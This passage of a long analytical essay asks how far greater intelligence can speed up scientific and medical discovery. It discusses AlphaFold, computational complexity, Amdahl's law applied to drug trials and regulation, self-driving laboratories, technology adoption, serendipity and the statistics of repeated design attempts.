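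Underdetermination is common in medicine. The Nurses' Health Study followed more than 100,000 American nurses for decades, and those who took hormones after menopause had much less heart disease than those who did not. The records fitted at least two explanations. Either the hormones protected the heart, or the women who chose them and kept taking them differed from the others in some way that did. Many doctors believed the first. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative published a trial that had randomly assigned 16,608 women to take either hormones or dummy pills. The women on hormones had roughly a quarter more heart disease.

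In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' records, following the women from the moment they started taking hormones, as a trial would. Most of the conflict with the trial disappeared. The old data had contained much of the right answer, but earlier researchers had asked the question badly. Believers in intelligence can reasonably argue that a cleverer analyst might have seen this in the 1990s and spared many women a harmful treatment. But Hernán's group already knew the trial's result. Without it, doctors would have had two skilful analyses of the same records with opposite conclusions, and good reason to run a trial.

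### What AlphaFold learned from old data

AlphaFold is the best example of a machine finding answers in existing data. A protein's folded shape largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply, but finding its shape was slow. The usual method was to grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and work backwards from the pattern, which could take months or years.

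Biologists had been determining protein structures by experiment since the late 1950s. In 1971 they began collecting the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which opened with seven structures. When DeepMind trained the second version of AlphaFold, about half a century later, the archive held about 170,000. Its American operators have estimated that reproducing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so reproducing AlphaFold's main source of training data would cost something like $17 billion.

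AlphaFold also learned from evolution, a far larger experiment that nobody designed. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If a change at one point in the chain usually comes with a change at another, the two points probably touch when the chain folds, because a change at only one would spoil the fit. AlphaFold compares hundreds or thousands of versions to find these pairs. The versions are the surviving results of hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, and biologists only had to sequence them.

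In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict, from their sequences, the structures of proteins that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Its median prediction scored 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, well over a thousand for every structure in the training data. At one structure a month per project, laboratories would have needed to run about 330,000 projects at once for 50 years to produce that many.

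Even so, AlphaFold left much laboratory work to do. In DeepMind's first set of human proteins, it predicted the positions of only 58 per cent of the amino acids with confidence, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's most confident predictions with fresh X-ray data. The errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and roughly one prediction in ten was badly wrong somewhere. The team recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. A correct shape is also not enough to predict what happens to a patient when a drug blocks that protein. Later versions predict how proteins fit together with drugs and with DNA, but they still do not model the patient's liver or immune system.

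AlphaFold therefore gives some support to each side. Kelly wrote in 2008 that nobody could work out how the body functions by reading the literature and thinking about it. For protein structure, a large part of that problem, a computer program did nearly that within a few years of DeepMind's starting the project. But it could do so only because biologists had already carried out slow experiments on tens of thousands of similar proteins and recorded the results in a common format. Few fields have such a collection. Ageing research, for example, has no archive of 170,000 treatments, each with its measured effect on how long people live.

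### Problems that grow too fast

Some critics think that intelligence would be limited even with perfect data, because certain calculations become impractical as they grow. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of demands, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. In planning a wedding, one demand might be "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or hire a band". With *n* choices, the best method known until October 2026 took about 1.307<sup>*n*</sup> steps in the worst case. At a trillion steps a second, a computer would need less than half a second for 100 choices, but more than 5,000 years for 200.

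The writer and technologist Ramez Naam used this to argue against the Singularity. He reasoned that designing a mind is probably such a problem, or at least one whose difficulty grows faster than the mind's ability. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence aimed at, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70 per cent of the AI's own intelligence, so self-improvement would stop. Naam's example of a difficult problem from nature was chemistry, including protein folding.

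In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists the premises that this kind of argument needs. Most important tasks must be explosively difficult, so that the best thinker can solve only slightly larger cases than others can. Solving slightly larger cases must bring only slightly greater rewards, and these slightly greater rewards must not add up over time. Gwern thinks every one of these premises is doubtful or false.

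The reply is most persuasive on approximation. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, but in practice people need a good answer to an ordinary case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is in theory intractable for large numbers of them. By 2007, programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. AlphaFold did something similar for Naam's own example, protein folding. It predicts most shapes nearly correctly without simulating the physics of folding.

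Gwern also points out that theorists leave out constant factors, meaning how long each step takes on a real machine. One thinker can work a million times faster than another even if difficulty grows at the same rate for both. If difficulty grows with the square of the problem's size, a millionfold increase in computing power allows a problem a thousand times larger. If it grows as 1.307<sup>*n*</sup>, the same increase allows only about 52 more choices. Constant factors are therefore a strong reply to Naam's square law but a weak one to exponential difficulty.

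Gwern observes that the AI designing a stupider successor could instead copy itself, and the copy would be no less intelligent than the original. Naam's follow-up calculations show improvement levelling off, but they assume a fixed amount of computation. An AI that kept acquiring more could keep improving, though each step would require more computation than the last. This answers Naam's claim about complexity, but the outcome still depends on the supply of chips.

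Gwern's remaining argument is that small advantages have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied that it would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and have about a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1 or 2 per cent can drive out its rivals, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. These are contests, where being slightly better than the opponent is enough. Small advantages therefore matter a great deal for who ends up with money and power, but they matter less for curing a disease, because being 2 per cent better than other doctors is not enough to cure a tumour.

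In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponentially many steps in the worst case, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to show that other problems in computing and biology are hard. The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic announced a refutation too. Gwern had listed this possibility years before, noting that some barriers rest on unproved conjectures that might be false. But the new algorithm is still much slower than the methods that computer scientists consider efficient, and whether P equals NP remains an open question.

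The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture weakens Gwern's best argument because it shows that approximation also has hard limits, at least in the worst case. Suppose an organizer wants to split a group of people into two teams so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A fast method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible split. The new proof shows that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. However, the record on the travelling salesman problem suggests that an AI would rarely meet the worst case in logistics.

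Chemistry is harder to work out by calculation. Each electron's spin roughly doubles the quantity of numbers needed to describe a molecule's electrons exactly, so a molecule with 300 electrons would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists instead use approximations that run quickly and are often very good. But an error of one kilocalorie per mole, which is small for these methods, changes the predicted strength of a drug's binding to its target about fivefold. Quantum computers may eventually do these calculations better. For now, making a molecule and measuring how tightly it binds is often faster than calculating the answer.

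## How much faster can experiments, approvals and adoption go?

Making and testing a molecule involves waiting that extra workers cannot shorten, and this serial time limits how fast researchers can go.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law also has a fuller form, for thinking that gets faster but not infinitely fast. Let *s* be the share of the elapsed time that nobody can shorten, and suppose that everything else goes *k* times faster. Then:

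speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

If a ten-year project includes three years of unavoidable waiting, *s* is 0.3. AI that works 1,000 times faster would cut the other seven years to less than three days, but the project would still take three years, a speed-up of about 3.3. AI that works only ten times faster would give a speed-up of about 2.7, so the further hundredfold increase saves only about eight months.

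Shortening the wait helps much more. If the researchers can reduce it from three years to one, even the slower AI finishes in 1.7 years, nearly six times as fast as before. They might drop an unnecessary step, find an earlier sign of the result, or run two steps at the same time. The main reply to Amdahl's law is that *s* describes how people work now, and only part of it comes from nature.

The Covid-19 vaccines show that faster design alone can save little time, but that the other steps can be sped up too. Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days later. Designing it instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the time. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and Moderna needed only eleven months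 because it overlapped the steps. It prepared each trial before the previous one had finished, and its factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Government money covered much of the risk. The epidemic also sped up the final trial of 30,000 people, which could produce a result only once enough of them had caught the virus. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would have taken much longer.

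### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known estimate of the overall speed-up in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and direct experiments through a computer. Amodei thinks it equally wrong to expect them to transform the world within days or to add very little.

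In the essay, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. He proposes measuring the marginal returns to intelligence by asking how much, and how soon, being smarter helps with a given task. He lists five factors that can keep these returns low: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Kelly and Stewart had already pointed to most of these.

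Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI geniuses held up by slow animal experiments might develop a cell culture to get the same answers sooner.

For biology, he guesses a speed-up of at least tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He reasons that more than half of the progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how many of these discoveries are made, because the same few researchers tend to make them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have.

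His example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which scientists adapted from a bacterial immune defence about 25 years after they first noticed it in the 1980s. This example is only partly convincing. In 2005 researchers searched databases and reported that pieces of the bacterial sequences matched viral DNA, which a better thinker might well have spotted earlier. But before anyone could turn the system into a tool, biologists still had to infect bacteria to confirm that it was a defence, and work out its parts in the laboratory.

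Amodei is very sceptical that the geniuses could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. The two views are compatible, because Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish but not how many projects can run at once. If every project takes at least five years, nothing new arrives for the first five, and then a hundred times the usual number of results could arrive together. (That would take something like a hundred times as many laboratories and patients.)

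Some critics find even the tenfold estimate too fast. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of the essay but argues that human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints limit progress more than Amodei thinks, though it gives no figure. Amodei argues, however, that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him, since a trial needs only about a ninth as many patients to detect an effect three times as large. But a strong drug doesn't make a slow disease progress any faster. A trial of the imaginary heart drug could recruit far fewer people and still have to wait years for enough heart attacks to compare.

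Other critics think Amodei is too cautious because he says little about AI that goes far beyond the best human scientists. Such a system might invent tools that speed up experiments, such as molecular machines or vast numbers of laboratory robots. It could also put more thought into each obstacle than humanity has put into anything, so these critics see no reason to assume the obstacles would remain. Amodei replies in a footnote that AI will keep getting smarter, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what it achieves. He hasn't shown that, and the critics are right that nobody knows how far a superintelligence could reduce *s*. But somebody would have to build and test the new tools, at first at the old speed, so the criticism is more persuasive about the tenth year than about the first.

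### Ten years from first patient to approval

Drug development is a good place to estimate *s* because companies and regulators record each stage. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that sells health data and research services. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the process has recently slowed.

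Before any of this, researchers choose a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, and then design a candidate drug. This usually takes three to four years (Singh, 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). The figures below for the three phases of human trials are from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Usual length | Drugs that move on | Effect of AI so far |
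|---|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate drug | 3 to 4 years | – | About 18 months in a few cases |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | More drugs pass, but no clear time saving |
| Phase 2: signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear effect |
| Phase 3: proof of benefit, 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | No clear effect |

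Multiplying the pass rates gives a success rate of about 6 per cent. *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts the rate at around 12 per cent, little changed in decades. For cancer drugs it is below 5 per cent, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

Even at their longest, the three phases total less than seven years, so much of the median ten years must pass outside them. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told reporters in April 2026 that 45 per cent of the time between the start of Phase 1 and the application for approval was "dead time" spent on paperwork, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. If that share applied to the whole ten years, removing all the paperwork would cut the time to five and a half years, making the process about 1.8 times as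 fast.

Overlapping trial phases also saves time. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses a trial in the nerve disease ALS as its model. Phases 2 and 3 typically take 6.7 years when companies run them in sequence, while the combined version takes 37 months. The main part of the trial follows each patient for only six of those months. Opening clinics and finding volunteers take up much of the rest, and better organization could shorten both.

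Regulators are trying to speed up drug development. In the FDA's pilot scheme, AstraZeneca and Amgen report agreed safety and benefit signals while their trials are still running. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months before the first human trial by submitting only the manufacturing data that Phase 1 requires. Another federal programme will pay teams over five years to try out trials without separate phases. *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that the programme's manager sees no reason why the teams could not cut the timeline by half or more. These are mostly targets, and faster review carries a risk. The bioethicist Stephanie Morain told Fierce Biotech that patients want new drugs sooner but also want them to be safe and effective.

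### How AI's drugs have done in trials

AI has clearly shortened only the search for a candidate drug. The best-documented case is rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Singh reports that this took 18 months. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in patients on a placebo.

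Insilico dosed the first patient in its Phase 3 trial in September 2026. About 320 people at 47 Chinese centres will each receive a year of treatment, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This trial alone will take about three years, compared with a year and a half for the search for the drug.

The two trials need 64 weeks of treatment in total, about an eighth of the median ten years. If that were the only unavoidable wait, the maximum speed-up for such a drug would be about eightfold. For the imaginary heart drug, which needs five years of follow-up, it would be twofold.

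Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 61 and 52 per cent of patients had at least a 90 per cent improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, compared with 5 and 4 per cent on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it cleared the skin completely in over 35 per cent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for an approved rival. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027. However, it would be a weak example of AI discovering a drug, because Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020 with physics simulations as well as machine learning, and Takeda's research chief told Reuters that human genetics had pointed to the target.

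*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* cites a small count in which 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 passed Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore concludes that AI has become good at designing molecules but does not yet reduce the uncertainty about biology. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but with only ten drugs, the true Phase 2 pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The Phase 1 advantage may be shrinking. IQVIA (2026) found a 75 per cent pass rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three years, not far above the FDA's general figure of 70 per cent.

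There have also been clear failures. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that Verge Genomics's ALS drug, which AI helped identify, did not get beyond an early trial.

Some companies now use AI to predict which trials will fail. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, simulates patients and gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials in advance. Five of the first six were right, and guessing by coin flip would do at least that well about one time in nine. The wrong forecast was for pelacarsen, a Novartis drug that lowers a fatty particle in the blood linked to heart disease. In September 2026 Novartis announced that the drug had not reduced heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial.

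Pelacarsen also shows the danger of judging a drug by an early marker instead of its eventual effect on patients. Blood tests showed within months that the drug lowered the particle, but only the long trial could show that this did not protect patients. Ageing research depends heavily on such markers. When Insilico re-examined blood from the rentosertib trial with six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins, patients on the drug measured 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than expected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. Nobody has shown that a drug's effect on these clocks predicts its effect on lifespan. Amodei, who expects lifespans to double, concedes that this could happen within his five to ten years before anyone is able to confirm it.

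### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, robots run the experiments and an AI system reads the results and chooses what to try next. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced one in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, in six rounds over six months, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Ran Itself*. The companies reported a 40 per cent cut in the cost of making a standard test protein.

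That is about 6,000 mixtures a round, far more than a person could manage, but only one round a month. Reactions of this kind take hours, so a better-organized laboratory might run several rounds a week.

Robots at Hong Kong Polytechnic University made and tested 50,764 solar cells from perovskite, a cheap crystalline material. Live in the Future calculates that a skilled researcher making eight a day would need 24 years to make that many. But perovskite decays, and buyers expect solar panels to last for decades. A standard test keeps panels in hot, damp air for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, as a substitute for years outdoors. Robots cannot shorten that test, and engineers can't be sure that it predicts the effects of real weather well.

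Automation can also find methods that people would not have tried. Physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States linked one AI system that chose experiments to another that looked for equations to fit the data. The two systems steered LED-type light 2.2 times more effectively on average than the team had before, using a method the physicists had never considered, according to the lab's *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control*. The gain came from choosing experiments well rather than from running many. Hur (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, describes an AI agent meant to reduce both the number of rounds and the cost of each experiment.

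Faster experiments are less useful if the automated analysis of their results is wrong. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. According to *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), early self-driving laboratories also had a narrow scope, worked poorly with other systems and relied on human-written rules. Self-driving laboratories have so far done best with experiments that are small, quick and easy to score, which excludes most of medicine.

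### The pace of people and institutions

A technology that works still has to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them each have their own timescale. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, courts and regulators change slowly, often for good reasons. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan estimated that AI will take decades to transform society.

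Electricity is a good precedent for this argument. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the central steam engine with a central motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Better motors alone would not have brought those gains much sooner.

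AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, spread much faster than that in 2026, at least inside AI companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of research and development work jumped within months. Chan and colleagues also report that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding to AI, and that Google uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. Government can adopt AI quickly too. According to TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data*, more than 80 per cent of FDA staff reportedly use the agency's own AI tool, less than a year after its launch.

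These figures count against any claim that institutions always need decades to take up AI. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is about how soon an organization changes what it does. An FDA reviewer who uses a chatbot to summarize documents still has to wait for the trial to end. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet Prospect reports that it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did about a decade ago, when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

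AI also spreads unusually easily within AI companies. Their staff build the tools, can usually test code by running it, and need no regulator's permission to try a new way of working. A hospital, by contrast, has to settle who is responsible when the system makes a mistake. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in such places, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact. The objection has some force because, unlike the electric motor, an agent that works through email and ordinary software needs no new building. New firms could also organize themselves around AI from the start and take business from slower rivals, although a new drug company would still have to run trials.

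Slow adoption can therefore delay one part of the Singularity prediction, the transformation of hospitals, courts and factories, by years. But it does little to delay the other part, the feedback in which AI speeds up its own development, because the companies that build AI are among the first to use it.

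## How much of discovery is luck, and can intelligence replace it?

Faster trials and approvals do not help if the drug fails, and usually nobody can tell beforehand whether it will. People call such a failure bad luck. They also call it luck when a scientist finds something useful while looking for something else, or when an unforeseen storm or war wrecks a plan. Intelligence helps with some of these more than others. An accidental discovery depends on someone noticing it. More tries or better choices reduce the uncertainty about which try will succeed, but some events may be impossible for anyone to forecast.

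### Unsought findings

In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to his London laboratory and found mould on one of his culture dishes. The bacteria near it had died. Fleming worked out that the mould made a substance that kills bacteria, and named it penicillin. He had not been looking for a drug. The bacteriologist Ronald Hare later argued that the discovery also depended on the weather, with a cool spell for the mould to grow and then warmth for the bacteria.

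Most of the time penicillin took to reach patients came after the accident. Fleming published his finding in 1929 but could not purify the substance, and few people followed it up. About nine years later Ernst Chain, a biochemist at Oxford, found the paper while reading about substances that kill bacteria. In May 1940 the Oxford team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the treated mice were alive. For most of the eleven years between the paper and this experiment, the finding was in print but nobody recognized its value. A machine that read everything might have saved much of that time, though somebody would still have had to purify the drug.

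The writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" for such finds in 1754. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, distinguishes four types and names them after Walpole, the sociologist Robert Merton, the engineer Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan:

- **Walpolian:** a search for one thing solves a different problem, as with penicillin.
- **Mertonian:** researchers find what they want by a route they did not expect. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when, as the story goes, he dropped some mixed with sulphur on a hot stove.
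- **Bushian:** research with no particular practical aim solves a problem that people already have. Wilhelm Röntgen was exploring electrical discharges in 1895 when he found X-rays, and within months doctors were using them to look at broken bones.
- **Stephanian:** such research produces an answer before anyone has the problem. In 1903 the French chemist Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, because a film of dried plastic coated the inside. Years later, reports of people cut by glass in car accidents reminded him of it, and he invented safety glass.

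Yaqub also lists four mechanisms of serendipity. A theory can make an odd result stand out, an alert observer can notice it, a mistake such as a contaminated dish can produce it, and a network of colleagues can pass it to someone who can use it. An AI system that had read every paper should be strong on theories and networks, and could do Chain's literature search in an afternoon, but it would still need experiments in which mistakes can happen.

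Nobody can measure exactly how often chance plays a part in discovery, because the record depends on what scientists choose to report. *Predictable serendipity* finds a reported lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries. It also argues that most unexpected discoveries come from new tools, so several researchers with the same tool could make the same discovery. X-rays are a good example. In 1890, five years before Röntgen's discovery, Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray picture in Philadelphia and put the plate aside because they could not explain it.

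If tools produce surprises, then building more instruments and running more experiments will produce more surprises, but someone has to notice them. A robotic laboratory that records only the measurements its owners asked for would discard a mouldy dish like the one that led Fleming to penicillin.

### Hits in scientific careers

Researchers have also looked for luck in the timing of scientists' best work. In 2016 the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues analysed the publications of 2,887 physicists with long careers, and of thousands of scientists in other fields. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and noted where each scientist's most cited paper fell in the sequence of their work. It was equally likely to fall anywhere, so if someone writes 50 papers, each has a one in 50 chance of being the most cited. Scientists do tend to publish their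 most cited paper fairly early, but only because they publish more papers then.

More scientists have hit after hit than luck alone would explain, so success also depends on the scientist. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's citations as luck, which changes from paper to paper, multiplied by a personal factor called *Q*, which stays about the same throughout a career. With equal luck, a physicist whose *Q* is twice as high gets twice as many citations.

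*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) found the same random timing in films, music and books. Stanley Kubrick's most popular film came 30 years after he started, while Michael Jackson had his biggest hit much earlier in his career. Christopher Nolan has the highest *Q* of any director in the data because he has made many hits, whereas a director with only one probably owes it to luck. There are other explanations of repeated success besides *Q*. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) finds that a person's best works tend to cluster together, although the cluster can begin at any point in a career.

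Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, doubts that *Q* measures ability at all. Misprints in references spread from paper to paper, and researchers have used their pattern to estimate that authors copy about 80 per cent of citations from other papers' reference lists. A paper that a few people happen to cite early will therefore collect more and more citations whatever its quality, so Simkin concludes that success in science could be completely random. Simkin's *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) reports a correlation of only 0.19 between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize.

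Copying is a problem for anyone who uses citations to measure scientific value. The low correlation between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize is much less damaging than it looks, because so few people win. If one scientist in 100 had won, *Q* followed a bell curve, and the winners were exactly the top 1% by *Q*, the correlation would still be only about 0.27.

Like Chollet's examples, these studies compare only people with people. Their most relevant finding is that a scientist's hundredth paper is no more likely to be their most influential than their first. Apparently, either decades of practice do not teach scientists to choose more influential projects, or something offsets what they learn. An AI system that did get better at this would have an advantage that even great scientists seem to lack.

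### Discoveries made twice

People often make the same discovery independently, which would be unlikely if discovery depended on rare strokes of luck. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. They argued that inventions become almost inevitable once the earlier inventions they need exist. Merton later examined 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. He thought that most discoveries credited to one person would soon have been made by someone else, had other scientists not dropped the work when they learned that somebody had beaten them.

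Such lists show that particular people are replaceable, but they are weaker evidence against the role of chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed this in 1963 with a simple model in which apples stand for discoveries and pickers for scientists. If 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 368 apples attract nobody, 368 attract one picker, 184 attract two and 61 attract three. Luck alone therefore produces many double discoveries, and about three times as many doubles as triples. In Merton's list the ratio is 3.5.

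Price's model underestimates how many discoveries have six discoverers. Merton's list has eight of them, but the model predicts about half of one, given the number of discoveries on the list with two discoverers. Some discoveries are evidently easier to make than others, presumably because new tools and earlier results have brought them within reach of everybody in a field. The lists contain only discoveries made more than once, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all discoveries these are.

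In Price's model, tripling the number of pickers from 1,000 to 3,000 would also cut the number of untouched apples from 368 to about 50. Chance would still decide who got which apple, but it would hardly affect how many were picked. As more pickers joined, they would increasingly reach for apples that somebody else had already taken. No number of pickers could get an apple that requires a ladder, such as a particle that only a larger collider could produce.

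### Buying more tries

The same reasoning applies to a single problem with many possible answers. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

In November 2026 OpenAI published a test of this kind for its general-purpose model GPT-6.2. Researchers gave the model the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the new proteins' shapes. Specialized models helped supply the amino-acid sequences and choose candidates, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. OpenAI's research partner Onava made and tested 322 designs, and 35 (about 11 per cent) bound their targets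 (Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026)).

At that rate, 20 designs give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one that binds. If only 1 per cent of designs worked, a laboratory would need about 230 for the same chance. A better designer raises *p* and a bigger budget raises *N*, so a laboratory can reach the same result with either. In both cases the project is very likely to succeed, even though any single design will probably fail.

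Skill has already replaced many tries in protein binder design. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find a few that bound. In the paper's own experiments, two of Anthropic's Claude models each received a long guide to protein design, then spent one or two days on their targets without human help on any design decision. Two outside laboratories tested 1,320 of the resulting designs, and 354 (27 per cent) bound. For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 new designs in an earlier open competition. At those rates, a 90 per cent chance of at least one success takes seven of Claude's designs or 62 of the competition's. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because its reading list included results from the competition. Biohub, a research organization,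 reports hit rates of 36 to 88 per cent for small binding proteins designed with its own specialized model.

However, the formula assumes that tries are independent, and these were not. Claude ranked its designs for each target, and 44 per cent of those in the top five bound. If they had succeeded or failed independently, 94 per cent of the top-five lists would have had at least one success. Only 27 of 41 (66 per cent) did, because some targets are much easier than others. On one target, 72 of 90 designs bound, while on another, a bacterial protein called MBP, none of 90 did. OpenAI's results were also uneven, with 18 of its 35 successes on one target and only one on another.

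At the average hit rate, 90 failures in a row would happen less than once in a trillion tries, so the failures on MBP must have had a common cause. Another 90 designs made by the same methods would probably fail too. More money cannot solve this, because the project needs a different idea, which takes intelligence or a lucky accident.

Medicine has both difficulties, since attempts are expensive and often fail together. About 6 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If they failed independently, a company would need to start trials of 38 drugs to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. It could test all 38 at once, with 38 sets of patients, but would still wait about ten years for the results. If all 38 acted on the same target and that target turned out not to affect the disease, they would all fail. Now that pelacarsen has failed, for example, other drugs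 that work only by lowering the same fatty particle may well fail too.

### A model of choosing well

How much can better choices speed up a search? Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple mathematical answer. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *q* are productive. With probability *b* it picks the best one, which always works. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *q*. Random picks happen a fraction 1 − *b* of the time, so

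success rate per test = *b* + (1 − *b*)*q*

In this model, *b* stands for intelligence, and a test takes the same time no matter who chose it. Here is how a clever agent (*b* = 0.9) compares with an ordinary one (*b* = 0.1).

| Productive share of the pool (*q*) | Clever agent succeeds | Ordinary agent succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 5% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 times |
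| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |
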